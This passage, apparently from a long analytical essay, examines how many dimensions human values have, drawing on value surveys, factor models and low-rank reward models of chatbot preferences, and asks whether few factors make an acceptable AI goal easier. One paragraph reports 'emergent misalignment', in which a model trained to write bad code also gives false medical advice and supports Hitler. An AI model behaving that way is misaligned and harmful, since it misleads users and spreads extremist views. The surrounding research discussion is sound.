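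Researchers gave Rokeach's survey and Schwartz's 21 portraits to people in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa. They also tested whether Schwartz's ten values cover Rokeach's 36, and concluded that Schwartz's model is nearly but not fully comprehensive.

### Combining questionnaires

In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Paul Hanel and two colleagues gave several value questionnaires to 271 British psychology students. They placed Schwartz's 19 values on the same map as six groups of values from a theory by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia. Each of Gouveia's groups pairs one of two kinds of need with one of three kinds of goal and is measured by three items.

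Most of Gouveia's six groups overlapped with Schwartz's values. The normative group, which covers obedience, religiosity and tradition, correlated at 0.71 with Schwartz's tradition. The promotion group, which covers power, prestige and success, correlated at 0.54 to 0.59 with achievement and both kinds of power. Schwartz's 19 values explained 14% of the variance in how often students helped others. Adding all six of Gouveia's groups raised this to 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

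Gouveia's "suprapersonal" group, which covers beauty, knowledge and maturity, overlapped less with the 19 values. Its highest correlation with any of them was 0.37, partly because its three items measured it poorly (alpha = 0.56). But the group did improve the prediction of helping when the researchers used only the values that correlated with helping. Adding items can therefore capture something new, even with a list of 19 values.

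The combined map fitted poorly in two dimensions, with a stress of 0.25. Stress fell to 0.16 with a third dimension and 0.11 with a fourth. The third dimension had items from Gouveia's questionnaire at one end and Schwartz's at the other, so the researchers think it probably reflects the different question formats rather than a further dimension of values. Combining questionnaires can add a dimension unrelated to values, much as the two item formats did in the first moral foundations questionnaire.

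Ronald Fischer, who had worked with Schwartz to compare values across countries, has also studied values together with personality traits. Traits describe how people tend to think, feel and act, rather than what they consider important. Psychologists usually group them into five broad factors, the "Big Five". In *Is the Personality World Two-Dimensional?* (2017), Fischer examines whether the joint structure of traits and values is stable across cultures.

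The Spanish researchers measured the Big Five in 484 of their students. Agreeable students tended to value benevolence, and conscientious ones valued competence. But emotional stability did not correlate substantially with any value factor in the five systems they compared. A joint analysis of traits and values with enough items on emotional stability would therefore probably need a dimension that the value questionnaires lack. That dimension would describe how easily people get upset rather than what they value.

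### The counts compared

The table includes results from earlier sections. "Individuals" means the researchers analysed differences between people, and "countries" means they analysed differences between national populations.

| Item pool | Respondents | Level of analysis | Method | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 Estonian value words | 294 people | Individuals | Principal components | 6 |
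| 383 German nouns and 299 adjectives | 456 people | Individuals | Principal components | 5 |
| 641 Dutch value words | 634 people | Individuals | Principal components | 8 |
| 566 Spanish value words | 532 students | Individuals | Principal components | 7 |
| English goal nouns | English speakers | Individuals | Factor analysis | 4 |
| Rokeach's 36 values | 6,768 Dutch people | Individuals | MDS guided by Schwartz's theory | 8 |
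| 48 of Schwartz's portraits | 6,059 people in 10 countries | Individuals | CFA | 19 |
| 36 moral statements | 3,902 people in 19 countries | Individuals | Exploratory analysis and CFA | 6 |
| 10 survey indicators | 78 societies | Countries | Factor analysis | 2 |
| 15 attitude questions | 63 countries | Countries | Factor analysis | 3 |
| 198 survey questions | 85,264 people in 56 countries | Countries | Item response theory | 5 |
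| 135 goals | People sorting by similarity | Perceived similarity | Cluster analysis | 30 |
| 161 motives | People judging similarity | Perceived similarity | Cluster analysis | 3, 9 or more |

The number of dimensions doesn't depend only on how many values are asked about. The Dutch list was eight times as long as the Estonian one but produced only two more factors, while Schwartz's team distinguished 19 values with 48 items. His team had written roughly three similar items for each value they expected and tested for exactly those values. The dictionary researchers had removed near-synonyms and kept only broad themes shared by many words.

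## What differences between people can and cannot reveal

Apart from the sorting tasks, every count in that table comes from differences between people or between countries. An analysis of differences can't detect a dimension on which people don't differ. Its results describe a population, not any one person in it, and they don't show why the items in a factor correlate. Researchers have at least a partial answer to each of these problems.

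### Values that everyone shares

Suppose a survey asks about twenty requirements for a good life, and every respondent gives eighteen of them the top rating. Ratings of the other two, religious observance and adventure, vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix has the items' variances on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. Only the two variances of 1 are nonzero, so the matrix's rank and participation ratio are both 2. Both would stay at 2 if the researcher added a hundred more requirements that everyone gave the top rating, or deleted the eighteen.

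Correlations with the eighteen items are undefined because the items' standard deviations are zero. Real respondents would make some mistakes, so the standard deviations would be slightly above zero. If one person in twenty ticked the second-highest box by mistake, an item's standard deviation would be 0.22, compared with at least 0.98 for the portraits in the European Social Survey's pilot studies. But these mistakes wouldn't produce a factor if they were unrelated to one another.

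The averages in the same data do provide evidence of agreement. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the average importance of the ten values in three sets of samples: adults chosen to be representative or nearly representative of 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54. Respondents rated each item from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's ratings to a common mean of 4 to remove national differences in how people use the scale. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the 13 national averages.

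| Value | Adults, 13 countries | Spread | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 0.27 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 0.27 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 0.18 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 0.42 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 0.47 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 0.39 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 0.52 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 0.39 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
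| Tradition | 2.85 | 0.55 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 0.41 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Universalism ties for second in importance in the national samples, and countries differ over it less than over any other value. Hedonism is rated well below it, but its variance across countries is about eight times as large. An analysis of differences between these countries would therefore reveal far more about hedonism than about universalism.

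Schwartz and Bardi measured agreement by correlating each country's ten averages with those of all the other countries in the set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The lowest correlation among the national samples was 0.80, for Chile.

The main exceptions were in Africa, where the mean correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation, at 0.57. In all the black African samples, and among students in Fiji and the Philippines, conformity came first and self-direction was unusually low. In a few of these samples, the answers didn't distinguish all ten values, so unreliable data may explain part of the gap. But the African samples agreed closely with one another, with mean correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, so the gap looks more like a different order of priorities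 than noise. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that large households with several generations depend more on obedience.

The order could also depend on which items represent each value. Schwartz and Bardi tested this with twenty random splits of each value's items into two halves. The importance scores from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average, after a correction for having fewer items in each half. So a different set of items would probably have given a similar, though not identical, order.

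These correlations describe averages, and individuals agree much less. Suppose people's ratings scatter around the averages in the first column with a standard deviation of one point, independently for each value. The variance among the ten averages is 0.56, so the ratings of two strangers would correlate at about

0.56 / (0.56 + 1) = 0.36,

while the averages of two large samples would correlate almost perfectly. The survey therefore supports the claim that people in most countries put the values in a similar order on average. It doesn't show that any one of them is unanimous. And because of the adjustment to a common mean, it can't show whether people in one country care more about everything than people in another.

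Schwartz and Bardi do not object to studying differences. They argue that a country's ratings are informative only when compared with the international baseline. The American students in their study rated benevolence highest, at 4.70, but that is only 0.11 above the average for students worldwide. Their ratings of achievement and hedonism were 0.52 and 0.70 above the worldwide averages. A description of what is distinctive about these students would therefore include achievement and hedonism but omit benevolence, the value they rated highest.

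### The population and the person

Schwartz explains his circle of values by conflicts a person experiences, such as having to choose between obeying and deciding for oneself. But his evidence usually comes from correlations across people, which can differ from the correlations within a person.

Suppose people who value their careers more than average also tend to value their families more, so that the long-run importance of the two has a correlation of 0.5 across people. From day to day, however, whenever someone puts more weight on one, she puts less on the other, and this correlation is −0.5. If long-run levels make up 80% of the variance in a single day's answers and daily shifts make up 20%, a survey on one day will find a correlation of

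0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3.

The researcher would conclude that career and family go together, although in each respondent's daily life they pull apart.

Correlations between people and correlations within one person over time are certain to match only if the process is ergodic, a term that the psychologist Peter Molenaar borrowed from physics. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025, not yet peer-reviewed) describes the two conditions for ergodicity. The process must be stationary, meaning that a person's means, variances and covariances stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for everyone. Studying one person for long enough would then give the same results as studying many people on a single day.

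Molenaar points out in *On the relation between person-oriented and subject-specific approaches* that all the standard techniques of psychological statistics, including factor analysis, analyse variation between people. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that the results can be applied to individuals only under strict conditions that rarely hold. Borsboom and Haslbeck likewise write in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that results from analysing variation between people rarely transfer to variation within a person, or vice versa.

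Values are not homogeneous, because people differ in their long-run averages. Questionnaires find these lasting differences, and Schwartz and his colleagues study them. Values may not be quite stationary either. *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026) analysed answers from 31,981 people in the United States over more than 13 years. The importance of conformity, power, achievement and benevolence rose and fell twice a year, with peaks at different times for different values. Different people answered in different months, so this is direct evidence about the population's averages but only indirect evidence about individuals.

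When these conditions fail, the two structures may still look alike, but we can't assume they do, so several teams have checked.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) looked for the circle in individual people's ratings, using unfolding. This method places people and values as points on the same map, and moves the points until each person is close to the values she rates highly and far from those she rates low. A rating of 6 out of 6 becomes a distance of 0, and a rating of 1 becomes a distance of 5. Someone placed near stimulation, at the edge of the circle, should be far from conformity on the opposite side. If a respondent rated both of them highly and everything else low, no point on the map would match her ratings.

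They tried this on five samples: 327 psychology students and 69 other students in Britain, 2,261 people representing the British population, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. The values formed a clear circle every time, largely in the order the theory predicts, and the map fitted most people's ratings well. These results support Schwartz's explanation better than another map of correlations would, because the method uses each person's own pattern of ratings.

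Unfolding can produce a circle too easily. Borg and Bardi (2016) explain in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that if an analyst computed the distances by subtracting the ratings from 100 instead of 6, all the distances would lie between 94 and 99. Everyone would end up in the middle of a ring of values, and the fit would look excellent whatever people had answered. The order of the values around the ring is therefore better evidence than the ring itself. Unfolding also places all respondents on one map, so it shows how well each person fits a common structure but doesn't discover a separate structure for each person.

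The analysis also used mean-centred ratings, which removed each person's average. Borg and Bardi repeated it with the original ratings and needed a third dimension. The circle still lay in a plane, and people's distances from that plane corresponded to their average ratings. Borg and Bardi argue that this average can reflect how much values guide a person overall, as well as a habit of giving high ratings. If so, the two-dimensional circle leaves out a real dimension.

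A person's profile at one moment still doesn't show what happens when her priorities shift. For *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues ran four longitudinal studies, the first with 811 secondary-school students in Germany and neighbouring countries. When one value became more important to people, neighbouring values on the circle tended to become slightly more important too, and opposite values less important. But the students answered only twice, so there was only one change per value for each student. The researchers had to compare students with each other to see how the changes go together.

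To calculate correlations within one person, researchers need many measurements of that person. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, participants installed an app that prompted them seven times a day for a week. At each prompt, they wrote down what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes, said whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, by Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, used real-time ratings for 13,873 actions by 374 people to test Schwartz's claim that the circle comes from conflicts in everyday behaviour.

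The most direct comparison of value structures between and within people is by Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*. They collected questionnaires and a week of everyday ratings from adults at three points several weeks apart, with 449, 293 and 218 participants. They calculated the structure of general values and of momentary values, both between people and within people. All four structures were stable over time and partly matched Schwartz's circle.

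People also vary in how well their own priorities fit the circle. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues found that young people whose values were less organised at the start of the study were more likely to change their priorities later.

Values are therefore arranged within people roughly as they are across people, but none of these tests measures how many independent values an individual has. One person's ratings can form a circle whether their values have two dimensions or many, and the same was true of Schwartz's map.

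### One factor, many causes

The factor model treats a factor as a cause of the answers, but many separate causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists have argued about this mostly in research on intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, and Charles Spearman inferred a single general ability from this in 1904. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that positive correlations could arise without a general ability.

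In Thomson's sampling model, each test draws on many small, independent causes, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. Answers to survey items about values can correlate for the same reason. The answer to an item about money might depend on a frugal childhood, an uncle's bankruptcy, an advertisement, the rent, and dozens of other influences, many of which also affect answers to other items.

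Suppose there are 100 independent causes of equal size, and each of ten items adds up a random half of them. Any two items share about 25 of their 50 causes, so they correlate at about

25 / 50 = 0.5.

The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, or 55% of the variance. The other nine are each around 0.5, so a researcher would report one factor. The correlations would vary because some pairs of items share 20 causes and others 30, but most would lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

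The model still produces the same pattern of correlations as a single factor when items depend on different numbers of causes. If one item depends on a share *p* of the causes and another on a share *q*, both chosen at random, their expected correlation is √(*pq*). A single-factor model with loadings of √*p* and √*q* gives the same correlation, so researchers could not tell from the correlations alone whether there was one cause or a hundred.

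Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another alternative in 2006, the mutualism model. In their account, mental abilities develop separately but help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn new words. When growth ends, the level of each ability is

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Kᵢ is the level that ability *i* would have reached from a person's genes and surroundings alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*. The abilities will correlate even if the Ks are unrelated across people.

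With ten abilities, equally variable and unrelated Ks, and M = 0.075 for every pair, any two abilities correlate at 0.50 and the first component accounts for 55% of the variance. The sampling model with its hundred causes gives the same result, as does a single common cause with loadings of 0.71.

Values would have to weaken as well as strengthen each other. Bardi and colleagues describe how this could happen. Someone who has come to care more about both obedience and independence will feel torn whenever her boss asks for something she objects to. After enough of these conflicts, she may come to care less about one value in order to keep the other. Such adjustments between values would then produce the circle without any underlying factors.

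An experiment can help to separate these explanations, because changing one value directly should change the others if values influence one another, but not if a common cause produces the correlations. Bardi and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which Gregory Maio and others changed one value. Values of the same higher-order type moved in the same direction, and those of the opposite type moved in the opposite direction. This favours mutual influence, although the exercise meant to change one value could also have directly affected its neighbours or their common cause.

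The best evidence for common causes comes from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins correlate at 0.4 on a value and fraternal twins at 0.2, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 40% of the variance. The calculation assumes that identical twins' environments don't make their values more alike than fraternal twins' environments do. Keller and colleagues (1992) reduced that problem by studying twins raised apart, though they had only a few dozen pairs. They estimated that genes account for about 40% of the variance in work values, such as wanting achievement or comfort from a job. Schermer and colleagues later found genetic influences on the values that Schwartz's portraits measure.

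Twins can also help test whether a factor behaves like a single cause. If one twin's concern for care predicts the other's concern for fairness better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, then shared genes contribute to the link between the two. In a stricter test, researchers fit a "common pathway" model, in which genes and environment affect the factor, and the factor affects the answers. The factor must then pass on the same mixture of genetic and environmental influence to every answer. If genes and environment produced the correlations by separate routes, this model should usually fit badly.

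Zakharin and Bates, who had split the moral foundations into seven, fitted models of this kind to two samples of twins. They found substantial genetic influence on the individualizing and binding factors and on a general factor. Care, fairness and purity also had genetic influences of their own, so the broad factors did not account for all the genetic influence. Smith, Hatemi and colleagues had earlier found little evidence that moral foundations are heritable. The two teams used different samples and models, and it is not clear which result a larger study would support.

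Even high heritability wouldn't show that a factor has a single cause. In the sampling example, if genes account for 40% of the variance in each of the 100 causes, they also account for 40% of the variance in every item and in the first component. Psychological traits are usually influenced by thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, which is closer to Thomson's model than to Spearman's. Twin studies can show that the correlations don't come only from the questionnaire or from political fashion.

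### What the residual contains

Whatever causes the factors, they leave much of the variation in people's answers to each item unexplained. The factors capture every real difference that the items can measure if this residual is only error, but if part of it is stable, people also differ in ways that the factors miss.

The simplest test is to ask the same people twice. According to Bardi and colleagues, the value scores of people whose lives haven't changed much correlate at about 0.90 over a month and about 0.60 over two years. The one-month correlation is surprisingly high for scales whose items often correlate only moderately with each other.

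If the three items that measure a value correlate at 0.44 with each other, their Cronbach's alpha is 0.70. Alpha is calculated as if everything the items don't share were error, which would make 30% of the variance in the scores error. But if the scores correlate at 0.90 over a month, at most 10% of their variance can be temporary, so at least 20% of the variance must be stable content specific to single items.

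The same figures imply that, if the shared part doesn't change over the month, a typical item's scores must correlate at about 0.81 between the two occasions for the whole scale to correlate at 0.90. Of the item's variance, 44% is shared with the other two items, 37% is stable but specific to the item, and 19% is error, so the factor would miss nearly half of the item's stable variation.

Some of this stable part may be trivial. People may remember what they answered last month, or always read the word "expensive" in their own way. To rule this out, researchers can ask someone who knows the respondent well, because that person doesn't share the respondent's memory of the questionnaire.

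In 2017, René Mõttus and his colleagues had German twins and people who knew them describe the twins on a 240-item personality questionnaire. They removed from each item the variation that the questionnaire's 30 narrow traits could explain, leaving a residual. Most residuals were stable over time, and most also correlated between the twins' own answers and their acquaintances'. Memory of earlier answers could not produce this agreement between two people. Nearly half of the residuals in the self-reports showed genetic influence.

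Residuals also help predict how people live. Seeboth and Mõttus (2018) used data from 8,719 people in Britain to predict 40 outcomes, including aspects of health, work and behaviour. They compared the Big Five personality factors with the 50 single items that measured them, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the models. This matters because 50 predictors will always fit the original data better than five. The items explained about 30% more variance on average. For example, if the factors explained 5% of the variance in an outcome, the items would typically explain about 6.5%.

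Both studies were about personality traits, which may differ from values in this respect. The nearest comparison for values is between Schwartz's 10 broad and 19 narrower values. The narrower ones explained between 15% and 18% more of the variance in people's opinions on money and same-sex couples. That gain is smaller, but each narrower value is an average of two or three items, and averaging had already removed most of what is specific to a single item. A fairer test would predict the same opinions from the 48 single items, in people whose answers had not been used to fit the model.

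## Whether few factors mean few constraints on an acceptable goal

Survey researchers use factors to describe people. In the alignment debate, the same factors have become a reason to hope that an AI system's goal has only a few things to get right. The inference has several steps:

1. In surveys, a few factors account for most of the stable variation in what people value.
2. Human values therefore have few dimensions, so a person's positions on the factors determine nearly everything that person values.
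3. A goal that is right on those few dimensions will be close to right on everything else people value.
4. A goal is much more likely to be right on a few dimensions than on many.
5. An acceptable goal is therefore a much larger target than a long list of human values suggests.

Premise 4 follows from simple arithmetic (*p*ⁿ). Premise 1 is doubtful, because the retest figures suggest that factors may leave nearly half of the stable variation in a typical item unexplained. Premise 2 leaves out whatever everyone values equally, which no factor can reflect. Even if premises 1 and 2 were true, the conclusion would still depend on premise 3, where a claim about how people differ becomes a claim about how a machine's goal can go wrong.

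### The argument from evolution

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues from evolution rather than from surveys that human motivation was shaped through narrow channels, which let a small genetic change alter one kind of behaviour without disturbing the rest. This is the best support for the first two premises, because the dimensions would then come from how the brain is built rather than from a researcher's choice of questions. The post leaves open what the channels are, but its main candidate is the "steering system" described by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. This system consists of innate circuits, partly in the brainstem, that supply the learning parts of the brain with drives and rewards.

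The post also argues that contradictions in people's values are what one would expect if evolution had squeezed many aims through a few channels, and that the compressed signal may be easier to learn than a coherent but complicated one. Many writers on alignment worry instead that these contradictions leave a system nothing definite to learn.

The post's figure of 20 billion demonstrations for a thousand features comes from Abbeel and Ng's bound. According to the bound, a learner has seen enough demonstrations if their number is at least

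2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k*/δ).

Here *k* is the number of features, ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. γ sets how far into the future the goal extends, which is about a hundred steps at γ = 0.99. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, but the post treats it as the number a learner needs. A learner might need far fewer, so the 20 billion figure isn't evidence that complex values can't be learned. Shortening the horizon from a hundred steps to ten also makes the figure a hundred times smaller, even with the same number of features.

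*k* is also not the number of factors in a survey. The tenants who rated twelve features of a flat differed along only one dimension, but a learner who knew nothing about flats would have to learn how much each of the twelve matters. Learning one dimension is enough only if the learner already knows about the nine features that every tenant wants.

One commenter on the post doubts that the evolved channels make values simple. Any effective learner, including the brain, favours simple solutions anyway. A simple reward system can still train complicated values, because people's values also depend on their experiences. The reward system may not be very simple either. According to the post, Byrnes speaks of thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program).

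The post's author concedes in the comments that the argument covers evolved agents, while people design AI systems. The values of a system without such channels might be harder to infer and stabilise. In a system with them, good behaviour in one area might spread to others, but not necessarily in a form people would accept. The evolutionary argument therefore does not support premise 3.

The post also proposes a test in which researchers would ask people to choose between many pairs of options that involve values, and track how well each person's earlier choices predict their later ones. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. This would be a good way to measure how many numbers it takes to tell one person's values from another's. But it would not reveal shared values, because a model that had learned them from other people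 would need no comparisons to predict them in a new person.

### Low-rank models of preferences

AI researchers have run a similar test on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model converts an answer into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the list of weights is called a direction.

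The post cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a few dimensions capture most of the variation in preferences. The researchers took 550,000 pairs of answers, subtracted the embedding of the rejected answer in each pair from that of the preferred one, and computed the principal components of the differences. Each embedding had 2,048 numbers, so this gave 2,048 components, each of which can serve as a small reward model. They then used five examples of a particular preference, such as a liking for humour or scientific rigour, to set each component's weight.

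With the 100 largest components, this method predicted 90.0% of further choices, compared with 71.4% for a single reward model trained on the same data. Adding more components helped little. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from using many directions, whether or not they were principal components.

The components also describe pairs of answers rather than people. The analysis used no information about who made each choice, and a language model supplied some of the labels. A large component is a way in which preferred and rejected answers often differ. Luo and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the differences average to zero, which can be ensured by subtracting the average. If the preferred answer were more truthful by the same amount in every pair, this subtraction would remove truthfulness from the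 analysis.

Other teams have kept track of who chose what. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user a personal reward function,

*r*ᵤ = *w*ᵤ₁φ₁ + *w*ᵤ₂φ₂ + … + *w*ᵤₖφₖ,

where the φs are scoring functions that all users share, and the *w*s are user *u*'s weights. This resembles factor analysis, with the weights as the person's positions on the factors. The model is "low-rank" because *K*, the number of shared functions, is small. Bose and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 and chose whichever predicted best on data set aside for that purpose. On PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, they reported an accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for one reward model shared by everyone.

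That gain is not reliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the published code stored preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. When they corrected this, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model the method starts from. Correspondence with the method's creators indicated that the error had affected the published figures too.

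Eldagla and colleagues then divided each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. They fitted this model to 200 users of Community Alignment, another preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations didn't help even for users with at least 250 comparisons, well beyond the 150 at which, according to the post, predictions for ten dimensions should level off.

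The method can find personal differences when they are large enough. For simulated users with opposing tastes, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, while a single common direction predicted only 52%. The method also recovered opposing preferences that the team had planted in the real PRISM embeddings. The team cautions that the method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent differently.

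Taken at face value, the result for Community Alignment would mean that people's preferences differ along zero detectable dimensions. A chatbot would still have to get things right to be acceptable. The common direction alone consists of 4,096 numbers, which are useful only with the eight-billion-parameter model that produces the embeddings. Even with that model, the direction mispredicts about one choice in three.

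The simulated users also show that the number of components can depend on a technical choice. Bose and colleagues' model doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs one component for people who like long answers and another for people who dislike them. Eldagla and colleagues' model allows negative weights, so it needs only one component. The two models predicted equally well, at about 89%.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that using more than six shared functions brought diminishing returns, the kind of levelling-off the post predicts. But each user supplied only 40 answers, and each additional function requires estimating another weight from them, so the best number might be higher with more data. The experiment used PRISM's prompts, but language models playing the users supplied the preferences, because the real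 participants had rarely judged the same responses.

The method also assumes that the dimension is low. Shenfeld and colleagues say so at the start, and *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) likewise states the assumption that users vary along only a few dimensions within a larger space of preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) adds that earlier models of this kind treat each user's weights as exactly known, even though the weights are estimated from limited data. Good predictions from a low-rank model show that its few dimensions are useful, but they don't rule out others.

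Even very accurate predictions don't prove that a list of dimensions is complete. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), ratings of speech samples on five dimensions predicted which sample people preferred overall about 92% of the time, but the paper warns that this doesn't show that the five dimensions are complete. For instance, if every sample is in a language the listener understands, language can't affect the choices, but listeners would still reject a system that spoke a language they didn't understand.

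### Correlations among people and among errors

Most people's left and right feet are nearly the same length, so a survey that measured both would find one factor. A factory that makes left and right shoes on separate machines still has two settings to get right. The correlation between left and right foot lengths helps the factory only if something links the machines.

The same is true of a goal. Premise 3 requires that a process that gets one value right also tends to get the others right. Values correlate among people because of shared genes, upbringing, political parties and many other causes, few of which need to operate when someone trains an AI system. A developer might teach a system to protect nature with one set of examples and to tolerate other people's customs with another. A mistake in the second set could fail to affect what the system learned from the first, even if the two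 values correlate in people.

Errors can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to how people differ. A commenter on the post mentions "emergent misalignment", in which a language model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Researchers often find that one or a few directions inside the model control all of this behaviour. The commenter suggests that good behaviour might spread in the same way, so a model trained to be good in many respects would become good in others.

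This is better evidence for premise 3 than any survey, because it concerns a machine's errors. If a model's errors always occurred together, its chance of meeting *n* requirements would be *p* instead of *p*ⁿ. Real cases will fall in between. Correlated errors make complete success more likely, but they don't make every kind of failure less likely, because one bad lesson can then damage many values at once.

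The objection about the elephant also applies to these directions. The post also quotes a study in which four components inside a language model reproduced nearly all of the effect of training it on human preferences. This suggests that the training adjusted something the model already had, so the result isn't evidence that four numbers could describe human preferences to a system that knew nothing about people.

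A direction can depend heavily on the texts used to find it. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts and compared the resulting directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, even though both sets of texts about repetition looked correct.

### What a system might inherit from human data

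Defenders of the inference can answer that modern AI systems do share a source with human values, because they learn from human text. In *Computational anatomy of human values*, the blogger beren (2023) speculates that values are mainly linguistic concepts that people acquire by association and only then connect to their behaviour. In a comment elsewhere, beren argues that a language model trained on human text must already represent these concepts well, so later training only has to give them priority. Training a model to follow a strange morality that no human text describes would be harder.

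On this view, a model learns how values correlate as it learns the concepts themselves. To predict what people write, it has to learn that someone who hates cruelty to animals will probably also object to cruelty to children. If a developer then rewards it for kindness in a few hundred examples, it could use these correlations to infer much of the rest of what people value.

*Alignment By Default* discusses a similar hope, that a system might learn human values as part of learning to predict the world, so that developers would only have to point to them afterwards. It also considers why this might fail. A perfect predictor could in principle model the world at the level of physics, and it isn't clear in what sense it would have learned values at all. This worry seems less pressing for language models, which are very far from simulating particles.

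A more practical problem is that a model can know which values go together without having a goal that respects all of them, just as a novelist can describe a cruel character's motives without sharing them. Training has to select the right concepts over others the model knows, such as what raters happen to reward or what people merely say they want. The inherited correlations between values help only if training selects the right concepts as a group.

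The correlations may also hold only for the choices people normally face. In Yudkowsky's example, freedom and happiness go together only until an agent can mass-produce happy brains. A system that had learned to treat the two as one value would have no basis for detecting that they had diverged. beren accepts that optimising a learned goal too hard is dangerous, and suggests that a system should represent its uncertainty about what people want and act conservatively.

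Some evidence suggests that reward models merge concepts in this way. Eldagla and colleagues found a cosine of 0.98 between the directions for "safety" and "values" in the model they studied. By a measure similar to the participation ratio, their eleven concepts amounted to about 3.5 distinct ones. The texts used to define the concepts may partly explain this overlap. But if a reward model barely distinguishes two concepts, training it on one will also train it on the other, and it will unreliably score answers that satisfy only one of them.

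### How the tolerance changes the count

Even if a system did inherit the human factors perfectly, it might still not meet every requirement. Suppose a goal has ten features, each with an ideal value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Five features depend on one factor and five on another, all with a loading of 0.7. Each feature is then

x = 0.7f + e,

where the residual e has a variance of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. All the variables follow bell curves. The goal is acceptable only if all ten features are within a certain tolerance of the ideal.

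With a tolerance of ±0.1, the probability that a random feature is acceptable is 0.080, and the probability that ten independent features are all acceptable is about 10⁻¹¹. If both factors are exactly right, which is the most that premise 3 could establish, only the residuals can be wrong, and the probability for each feature rises to 0.111. The probability for all ten is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is nearly thirty times as high, but failure is still almost certain.

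The table repeats the calculation for wider tolerances and adds a goal with the same correlations as people but random factors. The last column shows how many independent features, each as hard to get right as one of the original ten, would give the same chance of success as the goal with correct factors.

| Tolerance | Independent features | Human correlations, random factors | Both factors exactly right | Equivalent number of features |
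|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.7 |
| ±1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 4.6 |
| ±2 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

How much the factors help depends on the size of the tolerance relative to the residual spread of 0.71. If the tolerance is much smaller than the spread, a goal with both factors correct still has almost as much left to get right as if the factors carried no information. If the tolerance is much larger, getting the two factors right is nearly enough. Every row has ten value constraints by definition, because meeting nine never guarantees the tenth, but with a wide tolerance most of them add little difficulty.

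Inheriting the correlations raises the chance of success less than getting the factors right does. A system whose features are correlated as a person's are can still be at the wrong end of both factors. In the row for ±1, the correlations raise the chance of success from 2% to 5%, and correct factors raise it to 17%.

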